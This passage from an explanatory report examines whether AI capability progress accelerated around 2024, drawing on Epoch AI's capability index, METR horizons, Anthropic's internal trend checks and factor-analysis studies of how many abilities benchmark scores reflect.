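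Epoch AI also repeated the fit on resampled data. A line with a bend scored better than a straight line in 90% of the samples on AIC and in about 80% on BIC. The size and date of the bend are much less certain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

Only six of the 17 models came out before the break, and their scores don't rise steadily. The frontier gained 22 points in the 15 months up to GPT-4, released in March 2023. It gained less than one point over the following year, then 27 points in the 21 months up to Gemini 3 Pro. A line with one bend can't represent two fast periods separated by a pause, so it averages the first fast period and the pause into a slow rate of 8 points a year. On these numbers, 2024 looks more like the end of a pause than a change to an unprecedented pace.

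But the early climb is very uncertain. The oldest model, DeepMind's Gopher, is a record-setter by default, and its score has an interval from 82 to 110. Epoch AI says its conclusions change little when pre-2023 models are excluded. When Ho and colleagues added their older scores, the acceleration fell from 1.95 times to about 1.7 times.

### How often the test gives a false alarm

Ho and colleagues checked how reliable the test is by running it on artificial data with a known rate of progress. In a typical setting, they simulated 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years, scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%. Capability rose steadily until a chosen date and faster after it, while the benchmarks kept getting harder at the original pace. They then estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one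 bend, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two rates passed a threshold.

With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months when all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which grew about fourfold when noise rose from half to four times its baseline level.

The test also detected accelerations in data with a constant rate, 38% of the time on average and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period observed. Even if the test never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a prior probability of 20% to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to flag periods for closer study, alongside other evidence.

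Their own result for 2024 fell just short of their threshold ratio of 2. This matters little, because a threshold of 1.9 would have been just as reasonable. The 38% figure also doesn't apply directly to the historical data, which cover well over a year after the break, not just the first few months.

### Comparing eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a more demanding test, in which it compared curves by how well they forecast the results of later models. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index built from mathematics questions, and an index built from WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The eight candidates were a straight line, a line that could bend once, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen continuously. The most extreme of these five, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite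 date.

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured its errors over the next six months, added one more model to the fit, and repeated the process. A curve that bends to follow chance variation in past scores tends to do badly on this test. Epoch AI also tried filling in the days between records with a straight line, so that a burst of frequent releases would not look like faster progress, and the main conclusions stayed the same.

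Progress accelerated on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Across these three measures, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models showed a jump in performance and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have been training their models. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change would be hard to detect.

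On individual measures, several of the continuously steepening curves forecast almost as well as the separate lines, so the test could not determine the shape of the acceleration. The shape matters for forecasts because a single step up to a faster rate implies steady progress from then on, while a steepening curve implies that progress will keep speeding up.

Later ECI scores fit a single increase in slope better than a continuing acceleration. The frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

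### Separate lines for reasoning models

Epoch AI updated the two-line version in September 2026. In it, the frontier rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning line ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, because Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model. The reasoning line is already 4.7 points above the other on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

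This jump could explain why the bend appears in April, five months before any reasoning model came out. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. If capability jumped in September, a test that forces the two parts of a line to meet will therefore tend to date the break too early.

Reasoning models are probably not the whole explanation. After the near-standstill between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the non-reasoning frontier gained 11 points in the year to February 2025. The average of 6 points a year doesn't show this change. Either progress in non-reasoning models had picked up before September 2024, or GPT-4 was so far ahead of the trend that the year after it looks unusually slow.

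The division into two kinds of model also groups together several changes that happened within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to use more computation when they answered. The scores can't show how much each change contributed.

### When a bend depends on the scale

Every result so far assumes that one point represents the same amount of capability at 120 as at 150. Gregory Lewis objects that nothing guarantees this on existing capability scales, since the distances between scores depend on which curve the researchers chose. The next table shows the best model of each year on three scales.

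| Year | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2024 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2025 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2026 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

Scale B doubles scale A's distances below the 2024 model, and scale C quadruples them. Both leave the distances above it unchanged. All three scales put the models in the same order, but after 2024 the rate of progress doubles on scale A, stays the same on scale B, and halves on scale C.

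Lewis accepts that replacing the logistic curve with another standard one would not change the overall results much. He is more worried that benchmarks changed at the same time as the models. Many benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The same capability gain also raises scores more on these newer benchmarks. Lewis estimates that their slopes on the ECI are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, and about twice as steep without the regularisation penalty.

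The ECI formula allows for differences in slope, so steeper benchmarks distort the trend only if the fit gets their slopes wrong. Suppose the newer benchmarks are twice as steep as the older ones, but the fit estimates them to be only 1.5 times as steep. The fit would overstate gains on the newer benchmarks by about a third, and correcting for this would reduce an acceleration of 85% to about 40%. This rough calculation suggests that such an error could account for a large part of the measured change, but not all of it.

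METR's horizons might have a similar problem. The shortest tasks in METR's suite are single steps of software work, and most of the longer ones come from a different collection. Lewis points out that progress speeds up at about the point where models finish the short tasks and start to pass the long ones. A small improvement on each step can become a large one on a long task. If a job has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on the job from 12% to 36%. The ECI and METR's horizons could therefore both show an acceleration in 2024 because both moved to multi-step tests as reasoning models arrived. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive.

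One reply is that some of the evidence depends only on which model scored higher, not on the distance between scores. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and it scored higher than any non-reasoning model in Epoch AI's series, including GPT-4.5, which came out two months later. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from its V3 model, came out 25 days after V3 and scored higher. Stretching the scale can't reverse either result. These comparisons are good evidence that reasoning training produced a quick improvement, at least on the kinds of tasks in the index, but they can't show that the yearly rate doubled.

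Stretching the scale to remove the bend would also change the shape of benchmark curves, which researchers could check. A curve that is smooth on scale A becomes half as steep below the 2024 model as above it on scale B. Every benchmark with scores on both sides would need a kink at that same point, which is unlikely across dozens of unrelated tests. But few benchmarks have informative scores from both before and after the break, which weakens this check. The check also doesn't address the worry that the newer tests measure a different mix of skills.

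The best evidence would come from a fixed set of tasks that can separate models across the whole period. WeirdML V2 comes closest among Epoch AI's four measures, and it shows no acceleration. Lewis sees this as support for his explanation because WeirdML V2's slope is shallow, while Epoch AI points to its unusual conditions and short history, and the result fits both accounts. The evidence that progress sped up in mathematics and programming is fairly strong, but it is much less certain that general capability began to rise twice as fast.

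### Anthropic's search for a new acceleration

Developers also use this kind of test to look for signs that AI is speeding up their own research. Anthropic (2026) did so in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, using an internal version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page in an online guide to the card, the internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results link these benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so the scores are not comparable with the public ECI. Anthropic reworded the card a day after publishing it to make this difference clearer.

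Anthropic split its trend at an earlier model, fitted a line to each part, and divided the later rate by the earlier one. According to *Overview*, another page of the guide, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which model marked the break. The score for Mythos Preview was also unusually uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

A single exceptional model can produce such a wide range of ratios. Anthropic later reported that the line through its record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year on the internal index, and that Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Suppose all the earlier models were exactly on that line, and the later rate is measured from the break straight to Mythos Preview. Then

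ratio of rates = 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × years since the break)

The ratio is 3.6 with the break two months earlier, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, 1.9 with the break six months earlier, and 1.4 with the break a year earlier. The model and its score are the same in each case, so a high ratio is weak evidence of a lasting change until more models follow.

Anthropic's next models did little to settle the question. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was only one point above the old line. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. Neither model set a record, so neither counts in the ratio. In June, Claude Fable 5, the restricted version of Mythos 5, was about half a point above Epoch AI's trend line on the public ECI, but Epoch AI had included that model's score when fitting the line.

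A change in the rate of improvement also can't show what caused it. Anthropic attributed the improvement in Mythos Preview to advances by human researchers and concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, though with less confidence than for earlier models. That judgement needs evidence from inside the company, because better ideas from staff and extra help from AI would change the trend in the same way.

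In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research, was not close to replacing the company's scientists and engineers, and did not cross the threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi notes that the internal index also showed performance similar to that of earlier top models, but objects that the tests of autonomous work are fully saturated, so the conclusion depends on Anthropic's impressions of the model.

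## One capability or several: factor studies of benchmark scores

Part of Lewis's objection to the 2024 acceleration was that newer benchmarks test a different mix of skills. The mix can also decide which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose system A solves 90% of coding tasks and 30% of vision tasks, while system B solves 60% and 50% (the numbers come from a fictional example in *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026)). If vision has weight w in the overall score and coding has the rest, then

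A's lead over B = 0.30 − 0.50w

With equal weights, A leads by 5 points, but B leads when vision gets more than 60% of the weight. The right weighting depends on what the ranking is for, so the scores alone don't determine it.

Two systems have a single order when one is at least as good as the other on every skill and better on at least one. That system never scores lower overall, however the skills are weighted, as long as no skill has a negative weight.

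GPT-5.5 scored at least as high as DeepSeek V4 Pro on all nine of CAISI's benchmarks, so no weighting puts it behind. Claude Opus 4.6 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by an average of 10.6 points on five benchmarks and trailed it by an average of 2.5 points on the other four, so their order depends on the weighting. If the five benchmarks are weighted equally with one another, and so are the four, DeepSeek V4 Pro overtakes Opus 4.6 only when the four get more than 81% of the total weight. Three of those four are mathematics tests on which both models score close to full marks.

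Rankings of many similar models are more sensitive to how the benchmarks are weighted. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models on six benchmarks. When they weighted the benchmarks at random, the top model changed 38% of the time. The model that ranked first with equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, the mathematics benchmark.

Two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.96), so weighting all six equally counts much the same ability twice. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tested an extreme case by listing a benchmark four extra times. The average model moved about two places in the ranking, but one moved 73. When the copies shared the weight of a single benchmark throughout the calculation, no model moved.

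### Counting abilities with factor analysis

Researchers use factor analysis to estimate how many separate abilities lie behind a table of scores. They first standardise each benchmark, so that its scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then assume that

score = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + remainder

In factor analysis, each factor is a hidden ability, and a loading measures how strongly a benchmark depends on it. The rest of the benchmark's score is specific to that benchmark. Principal component analysis, the weighted-sum method that Ruan and colleagues used in their scaling work, doesn't separate the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each.

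Both methods start from the correlations between benchmarks. If every pair of p benchmarks has the same correlation ρ, and ρ is not negative, then

first component's share of the variation = (1 + (p − 1)ρ) / p

For 12 unrelated benchmarks the share is 8%. For 12 benchmarks with correlations of 0.79 it is 81%.

Chance alone produces some correlation, so researchers need a rule for how many factors to keep. A common one is parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the matching factor in at least 95% of random tables of the same size.

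Published studies of benchmark scores have found from one to eight factors. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors in 29 models and another by Maimon and colleagues that found eight in 60 models. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in 156 models, which accounted for 75% of the variation.

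These studies used different tests and models, and the *ADELE technical blog* argues that such conflicts arise partly because the tests don't cover a wide enough range of abilities. The number of factors also depends on the rule used to choose it. In Zhu's data, parallel analysis keeps one factor, while BIC, which Epoch AI used to compare straight and bent trend lines, favours four.

### "One Capability or Many?"

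Zhu wanted to know whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step work with tools, measure something that other benchmarks don't. Zhu used Artificial Analysis's results as of 6 July 2026 for 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to be included, but only 103 had scores on the three economic benchmarks with the least data. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of which were economic.

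Zhu set four hypotheses with numerical thresholds before the analysis. The second has two parts.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | over 50% of shared variation | 74.5% | supported |
| The first factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30, highest of the factors | 0.505 | supported |
| Adjusting for date shrinks its share | by at least 15 points | 14.9 points (95% interval −5.3 to +32.7) | missed |
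| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | a separate factor after adjusting for date | only one factor overall | not supported |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | interval for the gain excludes zero, most benchmarks improve | gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | supported, with linear methods |

The 74.5% comes from a three-factor solution, although parallel analysis kept only one factor. A single factor would account for 100% of the shared variation by definition, so Zhu extracted three and treats them as exploratory. After adjustment for date, they correspond roughly to agentic and practical work, academic knowledge, and hard physics and reasoning. All four economic benchmarks depend most on the first factor, but the three are strongly correlated, so they look more like variations on one ability than three independent abilities.

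To adjust for date, Zhu fitted a straight line from release date to each benchmark's scores and repeated the factor analysis on what was left. The first factor's share of the variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This fall of 14.9 points missed Zhu's threshold by 0.1 points, which means little, especially since Zhu had based the threshold on a misreading of an earlier study. The wide interval around the estimate is a bigger problem, because it includes both no fall and a fall of more than 30 points. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the fall was 24.1 points.

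The evidence that the hypotheses came before the data is also limited. File records date the plan 59 minutes before the data, but Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards.

To test the last hypothesis, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The gain disappeared with methods based on decision trees, which did worse overall. Three factors also improved predictions for most of the eight non-economic benchmarks. A single score therefore misses some real structure, but that structure isn't specific to economic work.

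The first factor alone accounted for only 11% of the variation in the economic scores. It is not interchangeable with an average score, so its R² of 0.505 with release date doesn't show how closely a general index such as the ECI correlates with release date.

### How steady progress creates a common factor

A strong common factor can appear even when benchmarks test unrelated skills. Suppose developers steadily improve their models on 12 such benchmarks, and release date accounts for half the variation in each. With the date also standardised,

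score = √0.5 × date + √0.5 × variation unrelated to the other benchmarks

Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of √0.5 × √0.5, or 0.5. By the earlier formula, the first component accounts for 54% of the variation. Yet among models released on the same day, scores on one benchmark would be uncorrelated with scores on the others. The common factor would be the release date, and adjusting for that date would remove it.

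In Zhu's data, parallel analysis still keeps one factor after adjusting for release date. The average correlation between the 12 benchmarks is 0.79. If date accounted for half the variation in each benchmark, the correlation among models of the same age would still be about 0.58. The factor's smaller share of the variation after the adjustment describes how closely benchmark scores correlate among models of similar age, which is what a buyer choosing between current models needs to know. It is not a corrected estimate of how general AI ability is, because adjusting for date also removes real progress.

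Model size can have the same effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Zhu reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. A shared cause can even hide a trade-off. Across all 4,576 models in Sha and Zhao's data, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, have a correlation of about 0.5, but in a selected group of 188 models the correlation is −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to size, because larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks.

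Within that group, a single score has to be a poor guide to at least one of the two benchmarks. The highest correlation that a positively weighted average can have with both at once is

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

which is 0.42 when ρ is −0.64. Sha and Zhao found such negative correlations only in particular groups of models, so the result doesn't mean that mathematics and reasoning generally conflict.

### Claude's strengths and weaknesses

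In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham described a second pattern in the ECI's data. He applied principal component analysis to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variation and was close to a plain average, because all the main benchmarks had positive weights of similar size.

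The second component had positive weights on tests of agentic work, such as office tasks and operating a computer, and negative weights on two vision benchmarks and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

The component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Burnham also had to fill in missing scores from the five most similar models, which could make shared patterns look stronger than they are. But Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their one-number model, without filling in any scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the model's prediction was too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several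 Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the developers have optimised for different skills. It is not a fully independent check on Burnham's result, because much of the data is the same.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's advantage in software had lasted through most generations. Its weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the math scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general ECI.

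Burnham suggests two explanations for the large first component. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or developers may work separately on many unrelated skills because customers want them all. Either would produce similar benchmark scores. He takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the second, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not also produce exceptional results in advanced mathematics. The explanations lead to different forecasts, because under the second, a skill that developers stop working on could fall behind while the general index keeps rising.

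### Four abilities and human baselines

The one-number model fails more seriously when people are added to the scale. The model gives each benchmark the same difficulty for every test-taker. Graduates in science and technical subjects solve 98% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI, but highly skilled people working outside their own field score 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly less than they would get by guessing. These results fit the model only if GPQA Diamond is much harder than ARC-AGI. Any person or AI system that scores above 50% on GPQA Diamond should then also score above 50% on ARC-AGI. But many AI systems do well on GPQA Diamond and badly on ARC-AGI, so no single order of difficulty fits both people and AI systems.

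In August 2026, researchers extended the Bayesian ECI to four abilities and included nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Their formula is

expected score = floor + (1 − floor) × σ(sum of loading × ability − difficulty)

The floor is the score expected from guessing, and the sum runs over the four abilities. A strong ability can make up for a weak one if the benchmark depends on both.

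Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs at first produced two different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore added two assumptions. Experts had to be at least as good as less skilled groups on every ability, and each new model in a family was expected to improve on the last, with larger gains after longer gaps between releases. With these assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. Because the second assumption uses release dates, any trend in these abilities partly reflects the assumed progress, as it does in latent time-shift models.

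The four-ability version predicted left-out scores far better than a one-number version, with a log-likelihood about 1,000 higher (standard error 33). But the one-number version also had to fit people and the puzzles they find easy, where it was bound to fail, so the result doesn't show how much four abilities would help in ranking AI systems alone.

The best AI systems scored above every human group on scientific knowledge. The top score on GPQA Diamond was 95%, compared with 81% for experts in the field. That benchmark rewards broad recall, so the result doesn't show that AI is better at doing science. On abstract puzzles, the best systems ranked above average people but below experts in six of the ten runs, and below both groups in the other four. The question-answering axis gives almost no information about current systems, because nobody has run its main tests on them.

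### Comparisons that survive a change of weights

A single number summarizes most of an AI system's benchmark scores well. Epoch AI found that the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested several factor structures on more than 4,000 models by predicting individual held-out answers. With a single general factor, a correct answer had a 90% chance of getting a higher prediction than an incorrect one. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%.

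The extra factors matter most when systems have similar scores. A shift of six points, the gap between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software engineering indexes, could easily reorder the four leading models of 1 September 2026, which were within 1.5 points of each other. It could not reverse the order of GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are 24 points apart, even if each moved six points toward the other. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) calls a ranking robust when nearby weights lead to the same conclusion. By that standard, comparisons between distant generations are usually robust, as is a lead on every relevant benchmark, but a lead of one or two points on the general index is not.

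A separate scale is more useful for a choice about one kind of work. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit, then re-estimates a model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. These indexes can't show whether models are improving faster in mathematics than in software engineering, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

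Artificial Analysis instead chooses weights by hand for different uses and publishes them in its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, so users can see whether they agree. The engineering index gives 30% of its weight to engineering knowledge, 20% each to science and reasoning, and 15% each to two kinds of agentic work.

Separate scales matter even more for assessing specific dangers. The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build its cybersecurity index. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only four months behind in cybersecurity. An assessment of hacking risk should use the cybersecurity result, because weak scores in other fields don't make a model's attacks less dangerous.
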